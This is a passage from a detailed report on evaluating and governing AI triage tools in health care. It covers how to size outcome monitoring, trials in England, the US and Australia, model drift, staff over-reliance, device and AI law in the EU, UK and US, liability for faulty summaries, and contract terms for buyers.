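Before each stage, the operator should write down what would make it pause or return to an earlier stage, who has the authority to decide this, and how staff would triage everyone by hand in the meantime. Once the system has been publicly announced and thousands of patients depend on it, managers will find it much easier to explain away a bad month. The rules should cover lack of benefit as well as harm. For example, the operator might withdraw a tool if urgent patients are not being seen any sooner after a year.

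### How many self-care recommendations to follow up

Suppose 0.2% of the people a system sends to self-care have an emergency, and the operator wants to know if this rises to 0.4%. To compare two periods, such as before and after a software update, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

patients in each period. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.004, n is about 11,700, or 23,400 patients in all. The calculation assumes that the operator learns the outcome of every patient, that clinicians define a missed emergency in the same way throughout, and that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's.

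If the operator already has a reliable figure for the normal rate, perhaps from a long silent run, it needs only one new sample. With 4,600 patients, it should expect about nine missed emergencies at the normal rate and 18 at the doubled rate. It could then set two limits for each month's sample:

| Missed emergencies among 4,600 patients | Action | Chance in a month if the rate is still 0.2% | Chance in a month if the rate is 0.4% |
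|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | Review the cases | 5% | 82% |
| 19 or more | Pause unreviewed self-care | 0.3% | 48% |

The second limit, 19, is needed because the operator checks every month. Over a year in which nothing has changed, the monthly count has a 45% chance of reaching 15 at least once, which is tolerable for triggering a review but not a shutdown. Its chance of reaching 19 is under 4%. If the rate has doubled, the count has an 86% chance of reaching 19 within three months. That is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place, so a single clear failure, such as advising self-care for chest pain that has spread to the arm, should trigger a review by itself.

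NHS 111 gives about 4,300 self-care recommendations a day, so it could collect such a sample in just over a day. A practice that gives 20 each working day would need almost a year, so it would have to pool its results with others. By the rule of three, finding no missed emergencies among 500 patients is still compatible with a true rate of 0.6%.

### A triage tool in three American emergency departments

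*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a tool in live use at three emergency departments in one US health system. The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data, covering 180 days before and after each launch, to work out what the tool was worth to the hospitals.

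When a nurse enters a patient's usual details on arrival, the tool estimates the chance of three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery within 12 hours of the department's decision on where the patient goes next, and admission. The chances of the first two determine whether it recommends level 1 or 2, and the chance of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a written explanation within seconds, and can overrule it.

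| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the totals minus the other levels. Nurses moved many patients out of the middle level, where waits are longest, and into the lowest levels, which often have a separate fast track. After adjustment for other changes, the tool accounted for 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved.

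These are measures of patient flow. Patients benefit from shorter stays, which research cited by Levin and colleagues links to less illness and more satisfaction. But the number of patients rated at the two most urgent levels stayed almost the same while total visits rose by 9%. This could mean that nurses had previously rated too many people as urgent, or that they now overlooked some who were. To find out, an evaluator could look at everyone who later died in hospital, went to intensive care or had emergency surgery, and compare what share of them nurses had placed at levels 1 and 2 before and after the launch. The developers already needed data on those outcomes to build the tool. Identifying urgent patients more accurately would benefit them only if they were also treated sooner.

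The financial results show why a hospital might not wait for that analysis. Revenue rose by $15.4 million as visits increased by 9.6%. Levin and colleagues estimated that $12.6 million of the extra revenue was profit, assuming that 70% of the departments' costs are fixed. If every additional visit cost as much as the average one, the profit would be only $0.9 million. A full department could pay up to $66.02 per visit for a tool that made it 5% more efficient and still break even under the first assumption, but only $4.69 under the second. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that neither calculation includes the patient's perspective. Some of them work for Danaher and Radiometer, which sell diagnostic equipment.

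The tool probably accounts for fewer of the extra visits than this suggests. In Levin and colleagues' model, a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients, roughly half the observed increase. The comparison period for the first department also included the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many people avoided hospitals. The economic analysis also leaves out the 3,925 people who left before staff had decided what to do with them, although patients who give up waiting may be the kind better triage should help.

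### Two evaluations in English general practice

The University of Manchester trial of the PATCHS add-on is the kind of real-world study that Alamoudi and colleagues called for, and two of them, Evangelos Kontopantelis and Benjamin Brown, are running it. The researchers randomly assign at least 20 practices to get the add-on immediately and 20 to get it a year later. They then check whether the groups diverge using an interrupted time series, which compares the monthly trend in an outcome before and after a change.

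Practices see the AI as a selling point, and the researchers feared that those made to wait for it would be disappointed and stop using PATCHS. The company therefore doesn't contact the later group until its year of waiting is over. Meanwhile, the researchers obtain the AI's ratings of those practices' requests without showing them to staff, so the trial includes a silent run.

The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that a practice completes late (after 48 hours for urgent requests and 24 hours for emergencies). In earlier data from 80 practices, 6.5% of requests were urgent or emergencies, and practices completed about a quarter of those late. Patients and clinicians told the researchers that reducing the late share from 25% to 20% would be worthwhile.

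Speed is worth measuring, but the AI could reduce the share of urgent requests completed late without helping anyone. A request counts as urgent if staff mark it so or, in practices with the AI, if the AI flags it and nobody changes the flag. Suppose staff mark 100 requests as urgent and complete 25 late. If the AI flags another 50 milder requests and staff complete five of those late, the share of late requests falls from 25% to 20% (30 in 150). That is the improvement the researchers hope to find, although the first 100 patients waited just as long as before. The researchers also plan a second analysis that applies the AI's ratings to both groups, which should reveal this effect, and a buyer should look at that result first.

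The main analysis also assumes that patients who accept the AI's advice and cancel their request get care elsewhere without delay. Another analysis excludes these patients, but neither includes data on what happened to them. The trial will count emergency visits and admissions for each practice as a whole, but can't link them to individual recommendations because the company deletes the key that identifies patients before sharing its data. The protocol also rules out measuring effects on health, citing the variety of patients' problems and the cost of collecting the data.

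According to the researchers' simulations, a trial with 20 practices in each group has only a 53% to 72% chance of detecting the hoped-for improvement if practices differ moderately. A finding of no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the AI doesn't work. Brown, who leads the trial, works part-time for the company that developed PATCHS and owns shares in it. To limit his influence, the team published the analysis plan, appointed an independent steering committee, and arranged for the analysts not to know which practices had the AI. The trial's registry entry, the University of Manchester's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), gives a completion date of 30 April 2026 and lists no results.

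The second evaluation is at Wealden Ridge, the Sussex partnership where NHS England's app pilot cut the phone queue by 29%. A University of Oxford team and the company Visiba are testing a triage tool that patients reach through the NHS App. It combines the symptoms patients describe with information from their medical records, including a score of how complex their health problems are. This could correct a weakness of relying on described symptoms alone, because a tight chest is more worrying in a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, and he may not think to mention either.

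The project runs from March 2026 to August 2027 and has not reported results. It will examine waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care, value for money, and the experiences of patients and staff. The university's description doesn't include a measure of missed emergencies or any comparison practices. Visiba's Hannah Gibson said the work might eventually allow some pathways to be automated safely. The planned outcomes can't establish whether automation would be safe, but the team could still add a seven-day follow-up of patients who were not offered same-day care.

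### Australia's virtual front door

Healthdirect, Australia's government-funded health helpline, uses AI triage on a national scale. It describes its service as a single point of contact that directs people to self-care, a GP, urgent care, a hospital or a video consultation with an emergency doctor. Nurses answer the calls with help from software made by Infermedica. Healthdirect and Infermedica evaluated about 1.55 million of these encounters from April 2023 to March 2025.

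Infermedica's software is set to over-triage for safety. Even so, when nurses disagreed with it, they generally chose a more urgent level, according to The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*. They agreed with 83.3% of its recommendations and disagreed in roughly 259,000 encounters. The researchers suggest that nurses could hear signs, such as distress, that the software couldn't detect, but accept that the software may have been wrong. Linked hospital records could help settle this. If the patients whom nurses rated as more urgent were admitted much more often than others with the same software rating, the nurses had usually noticed a real problem, and using the software without nurses would be dangerous.

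Callers in the evaluation reported where they meant to go before and after triage. In Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows Healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare* (2026), the share intending to go to an emergency department fell from 37% to 25%, a drop of a third. But the number of these callers fell by only 12%, from 119,414 to 105,349, so the two percentages must have different bases. The count before triage also excludes the 43% of callers who were unsure where to go, some of whom would have gone to hospital.

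Callers' intentions also predict their behaviour poorly, as in the Portuguese study of Ada. The projection that Australia could avoid 19,286 needless emergency visits a year depends on callers doing what they said they would. The researchers note that no one has yet proven an effect on clinical outcomes, although Healthdirect says it redirects people "safely".

Australia has the data to find out how many callers sent to self-care went to hospital anyway, and how ill they were, by linking triage records to hospital records. *Outcomes of a state-wide virtual emergency department in Victoria, Australia* (Sher, Jessup and colleagues, 2026) linked patients of that service to their later hospital use. Healthdirect Australia's *Research publications* also lists a 2017 study that linked telephone triage to emergency attendance.

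### New versions and new patients

A monthly count of missed emergencies can rise even if the software has not changed. Suppose a system refers 90% of emergencies to hospital and 10% of other patients. If 1% of its users have an emergency, about 0.11% of the patients it doesn't refer are missed emergencies. If a local clinic closes and sicker people start using the system, so that 2% have an emergency, that figure roughly doubles to 0.23%.

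To tell whether a change in outcomes comes from the software or from the patients and the service around them, the operator can run the same set of written cases every week. If the answers change, somebody has altered the software, perhaps an LLM supplier without announcing it. If the answers stay the same while outcomes get worse, the patients or the service have probably changed. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend version control, audit logs and periodic revalidation for this reason. The PATCHS protocol identifies the AI model by a 32-character code, but practices get the latest version, so the trial's result could be an average over several models.

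Every new version should go through its own silent run. The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes a four-year study that does this for PATCHS. The researchers build new models, run the best ones in the background at practices that have the AI switched off, and only then update the practices that use it. They also study whether accuracy lasts over time and across regions. Clinicians can compare the old and new versions with little work by reading only the cases that the two rate differently. The PATCHS study, however, measures accuracy against the staff's own decisions, including their mistakes.

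An effective tool can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose a hospital tool flags the man with the tight chest, doctors treat him at once, and he never needs intensive care. His record looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records would rate men like him as low risk and stop flagging them. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the treatment each patient received and keeping the records from the silent run, when the tool had not yet influenced anyone's care.

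### Staff who defer to the system or ignore it

How much staff rely on the AI also changes over time. In the PATCHS add-on, the AI fills in the urgency rating and staff change it if they disagree. The trial counts an unchanged rating as correct, so if a receptionist stopped checking, every rating they handled would count as correct. Healthdirect's 83% agreement has the same weakness if the nurses saw the software's recommendation before forming their own view.

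At the other extreme, staff may barely look at the output. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, a Swedish interview study, staff often glanced at the AI's report and based the consultation on the patient's own words. They found the list of possible diagnoses overwhelming and not always relevant. This protects patients from the software's mistakes, but the practice is then paying for advice it barely uses.

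An evaluator can't tell from the overall rate at which staff overrule the system whether they are using good judgement or acting out of habit. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, staff who overrule exactly those 50 and staff who overrule 50 at random both have a rate of 5%, but the second group catches only two or three of the errors. An evaluator should therefore measure how often staff correct the wrong recommendations and how often they overrule the right ones. One way to do this is to hide the recommendation in a random 5% of cases until staff have recorded their own decision. If their decisions match the system's much less often in those cases, they have been deferring to it.

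Explanations don't reliably solve this. Alamoudi and colleagues cite research in which well-designed explanations helped clinicians judge when to trust a system, while poor ones made them rely on it too much. They suggest showing a short list of the main reasons and the system's level of uncertainty, and requiring staff to make an active decision in risky borderline cases. The hidden 5% also gives staff regular practice at triaging without help, which they will need when the operator has to switch the system off.

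## Laws and contracts that can compel evidence and correction

Most tests of a live triage system need material that the operator or supplier holds, such as logs, thresholds or a chatbot's standing instructions. If they refuse to share it, an outsider needs a law or contract that obliges them to. Which laws apply depends largely on what the maker says the product is for.

### European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Read literally, the rule could put a tool that tells people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance in class III, the highest. For class IIa and above, an independent assessor called a notified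 body must examine the maker's evidence before the product is sold. The maker must also keep a technical file, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, so a buyer should confirm a product's class before signing a contract.

The AI Act adds duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that sets priorities for ambulances. The list clearly covers a model that ranks people in an emergency department, but it may not cover a form that sorts requests for GP appointments, even though the form is also meant to identify emergencies.

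These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI embedded in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original Act, those products included medical devices. A triage tool can fall into both groups, so its buyer should plan for the earlier date. Under the 2024 text, most systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to sell before the deadline.

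Once the duties start, the supplier will have to document its data and design, manage risks, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The operator will have to keep the logs for at least six months. A patient who believes a decision based on the system harmed their health will be able to demand an explanation of the AI's role in that decision.

### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) draws the line differently. Under *Appendix 1*, its guidance on symptom checkers, software that identifies conditions matching a user's symptoms may be a medical device. Software that only directs the user to suitable care, such as a GP or the emergency department, is unlikely to be one. This is odd for triage, because the advice on where to seek care determines whether the man with the tight chest calls an ambulance. A tool that gave him only that advice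 could fall outside device law, while one that also named a heart attack as the likely cause might not.

A symptom checker that counts as a medical device is class I unless it "allows direct diagnosis", which makes it class IIa. Makers of class I software declare their own compliance, so a product that needs a notified body's approval in Germany might need none in England. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in 2025. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that self-declaration leaves the risks and benefits of many AI products poorly understood. ABHI, a trade body for medical technology companies, told the MHRA that enforcement in class I has been "especially low-visibility".

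The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the commission wants close supervision of new AI models at the start, continuous monitoring of devices in use, and a public search tool for safety information, including adverse incidents. The commission also recommends fines for manufacturers that break the rules. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but acceptance does not make them law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026 and a consultation on classification in 2027.

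England also has two mandatory safety standards for health IT that apply whether or not a product is a medical device. DCB0129 binds the developer and DCB0160 binds the organisation that adopts the product, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. To show compliance with DCB0129, NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The hazard log is the most useful of the three to an evaluator. It should contain an entry for a patient who never mentions pain spreading to his arm, and what the developer did about it. If the entry is missing, the developer probably hasn't tested for that case.

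These standards govern how an organisation manages risk but set no maximum rate of under-triage. Researchers concluded from a survey, reported by BMJ Group, that NHS organisations in England are "systematically failing" to meet them. The survey left out general practice, where many triage tools operate, so compliance there is unknown. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

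### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but federal law excludes some decision support tools. To be excluded, a tool must not analyse images or signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional check the basis for each recommendation. Software for patients fails the third condition, so CITI Program describes it as "generally device territory".

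The FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for some tools that give a clinician a single recommendation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that most of the earlier policy survives. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* points out that software for time-critical decisions is still a device, partly because hurried clinicians tend to rely on it too much. A tool that flags patients for immediate treatment in an emergency department is therefore probably a device, even though a nurse can overrule it.

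A tool can be regulated as a medical device without much evidence behind it. Most class I devices need no review before sale, most class II devices need a premarket notification, and most class III devices need full approval, according to NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulations*.

A separate federal rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bars hospitals and other providers that take federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include triage software and paper protocols. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A paired test is good evidence of such an effort. The cost-predicting algorithm that understated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so a search for such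 inputs would have missed it, although the general ban could still apply. The rule dates from 2024, so a hospital should check for later amendments before relying on its wording.

Some states have added disclosure requirements. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities and doctors' offices that send patients clinical information written by generative AI to label it and explain how to reach a person. No label is necessary if a licensed clinician reviews the message first. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. These laws apply to providers, so they do not cover a chatbot that someone consults at home. A newer California law covers chatbot companies, but it only prohibits them from implying that a licensed clinician is giving the advice.

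| Rule | Who can see the evidence | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU device regulation | Notified bodies and national regulators | National regulators, including by withdrawing the product |
| EU AI Act, for Annex III systems from December 2027 | National authorities; affected patients can get an explanation | National market surveillance authorities |
| UK device regulations | The MHRA | The MHRA, including by suspending supply |
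| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The adopting organisation, and NHS England when it assesses a product | The adopting organisation can stop using the product; NHS England can withhold its release |
| US device law | The FDA; the public can read summaries for many cleared devices and reports of adverse events | The FDA |
| US non-discrimination rule | The federal Office for Civil Rights, when it investigates | The same office, or a court |

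Patients in the EU and UK can also use data protection law to request their own records, including what they told the triage system and what it recommended. Because they cannot get other patients' records this way, they can show an error in their own case but not a pattern of errors.

### Where information becomes a medical device

A maker's duties under device law depend first on the purpose it states for its product in labels, instructions and marketing. Suppose the man types the same words into a symptom checker and a general chatbot, and both tell him to rest and see a doctor tomorrow. The symptom checker's maker may need a technical file and may have to report what happened to him, while the chatbot's maker may have neither duty.

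According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but it probably is one if somebody has adapted or directed it towards medical purposes. In the United States, the FDA does not expect makers of low-risk wellness software to register it or submit it for review, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies that want this treatment to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management. Such features are hard to avoid in software that tells people whether to call an ambulance.

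There are good reasons to regulate products by their intended purpose. People also look up symptoms in books and search engines, and a regulator that judged products by every possible use would have to regulate those too. No developer could produce clinical evidence for every question users might ask. A company required to do so might block health questions altogether, which would hurt people without a regular doctor.

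But a stated purpose is a poor guide to what an LLM does. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine a model's output, a problem that participants in the agency's own testing programme discussed. Kumararajah's opinion article *Ai&E* objects that millions of people now use LLM advice to decide whether to wait, book a GP appointment or go to hospital, although its suppliers have no clear duties. Regulating by stated purpose also penalises candour, since a company that openly offers triage has to pay for evidence while a competitor that describes its product more vaguely does not.

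The case for exempting general chatbots is strong when somebody asks what angina is, but much weaker when the software questions a person about their own symptoms and tells them how soon to get help, which no book can do. A rule based on that function would treat the two products in the example alike and would also cover the British tools that give only a disposition.

Until the law changes, an evaluator can at least check whether a product's disclaimer matches its maker's other statements. Under the MHRA's guidance on voice transcription tools, a disclaimer that contradicts the marketing does not limit a product's purpose, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology (AI scribes)*. A dedicated feature such as ChatGPT Health is harder to call general-purpose than an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's scoring guides, which reward appropriate escalation, also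 suggest that the company expects people to use its models for triage. But regulators should be careful about using such guides as evidence, because a company that is penalised for testing safety may stop testing it.

### When a clinician relies on a faulty summary

Suppose a triage tool never asks a patient about arm pain but writes "no arm pain" in its summary, and a nurse who trusts the summary books him in for the next day. English courts would judge the nurse by whether a responsible body of professionals would have done the same, and whether that body's view withstands logical scrutiny. No case has yet settled how this test applies to AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer. It tells clinicians always to check an AI result before acting on it.

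The nurse could have caught the error by reading the whole conversation, but a summary saves no time if staff have to do that for every patient. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that staff may let checks lapse as they get used to a system being right. A supplier should therefore not be able to name the nurse as its main safeguard without evidence.

The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that doctors could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in software they do not control. Doctors risk a claim if they follow bad AI advice or reject good advice. Suing the developer is difficult because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product mainly as tangible goods. The society wants Parliament to make AI developers strictly liable for defects, so patients would not have to prove carelessness.

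The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. Its two case studies are hypothetical. It accepts that taxpayers would usually pay, because state indemnity covers NHS clinicians. Its argument about incentives is stronger than its argument about fairness to doctors. If a developer pays nothing when its summary includes a denial the patient never made, it has less reason to fix the fault.

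The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a developer to disclose evidence, and will be able to presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove one. A developer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. The Medical Protection Society expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland, but the government has announced no equivalent for the rest of the UK. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability.

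### Terms to require from a supplier

A buyer has the most influence before it signs. The commission wants contracts to state which risk controls each side is responsible for, but suppliers may prefer to say little. Some AI suppliers write in clauses that limit or exclude their responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026). A buyer of triage software should ask for the following:

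- The right to export every conversation, recommendation, urgency rating and staff override, with the software version and threshold in force at the time. Logs should last for years, because a claim over a missed cancer may arrive long after the AI Act's six-month minimum. The right should survive the end of the contract and extend to the buyer's auditors.
- Thirty days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions, its thresholds or its directory of services, including changes by another company whose LLM the supplier uses. The buyer needs time to run the new version silently and the right to refuse it. Urgent safety fixes can go ahead with notice on the same day.
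- A test copy with settings for insurer, appointment capacity and clinic ownership. The buyer should be free to choose the tester and publish the results. Confidentiality can protect the supplier's code, but it should not cover error rates.
- Deadlines for correcting faults, set by the danger to patients, and the right to suspend the system without penalty. NHS Resolution also advises organisations to require adequate indemnity cover from the manufacturer and a clear way to recover money after a claim.
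- Payment that does not depend on diverted visits alone.

A fixed fee is the simplest way to meet the last condition. A buyer that wants to reward savings can instead deduct money for missed emergencies, using the ratio it has chosen for the referral threshold. If the supplier earns £5 for each needless visit it avoids, and the buyer considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the deduction should be £250. This only stops the supplier from profiting by a trade-off that the buyer has rejected, and is not an estimate of the harm from a missed heart attack.

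If a higher threshold keeps another 1,000 people away from hospital and ten of them have an emergency, the supplier gains £2,450 (990 × £5 − 10 × £250). If 40 have one, it loses £5,200. It breaks even at about 20 emergencies, which matches the 2% threshold from the same ratio.

The deduction works only if somebody finds the missed emergencies. If independent clinicians follow up a random tenth of the diverted patients, each miss they find represents about ten, so the deduction has to rise tenfold, to £2,500. The supplier should have no say in which patients the clinicians follow up.
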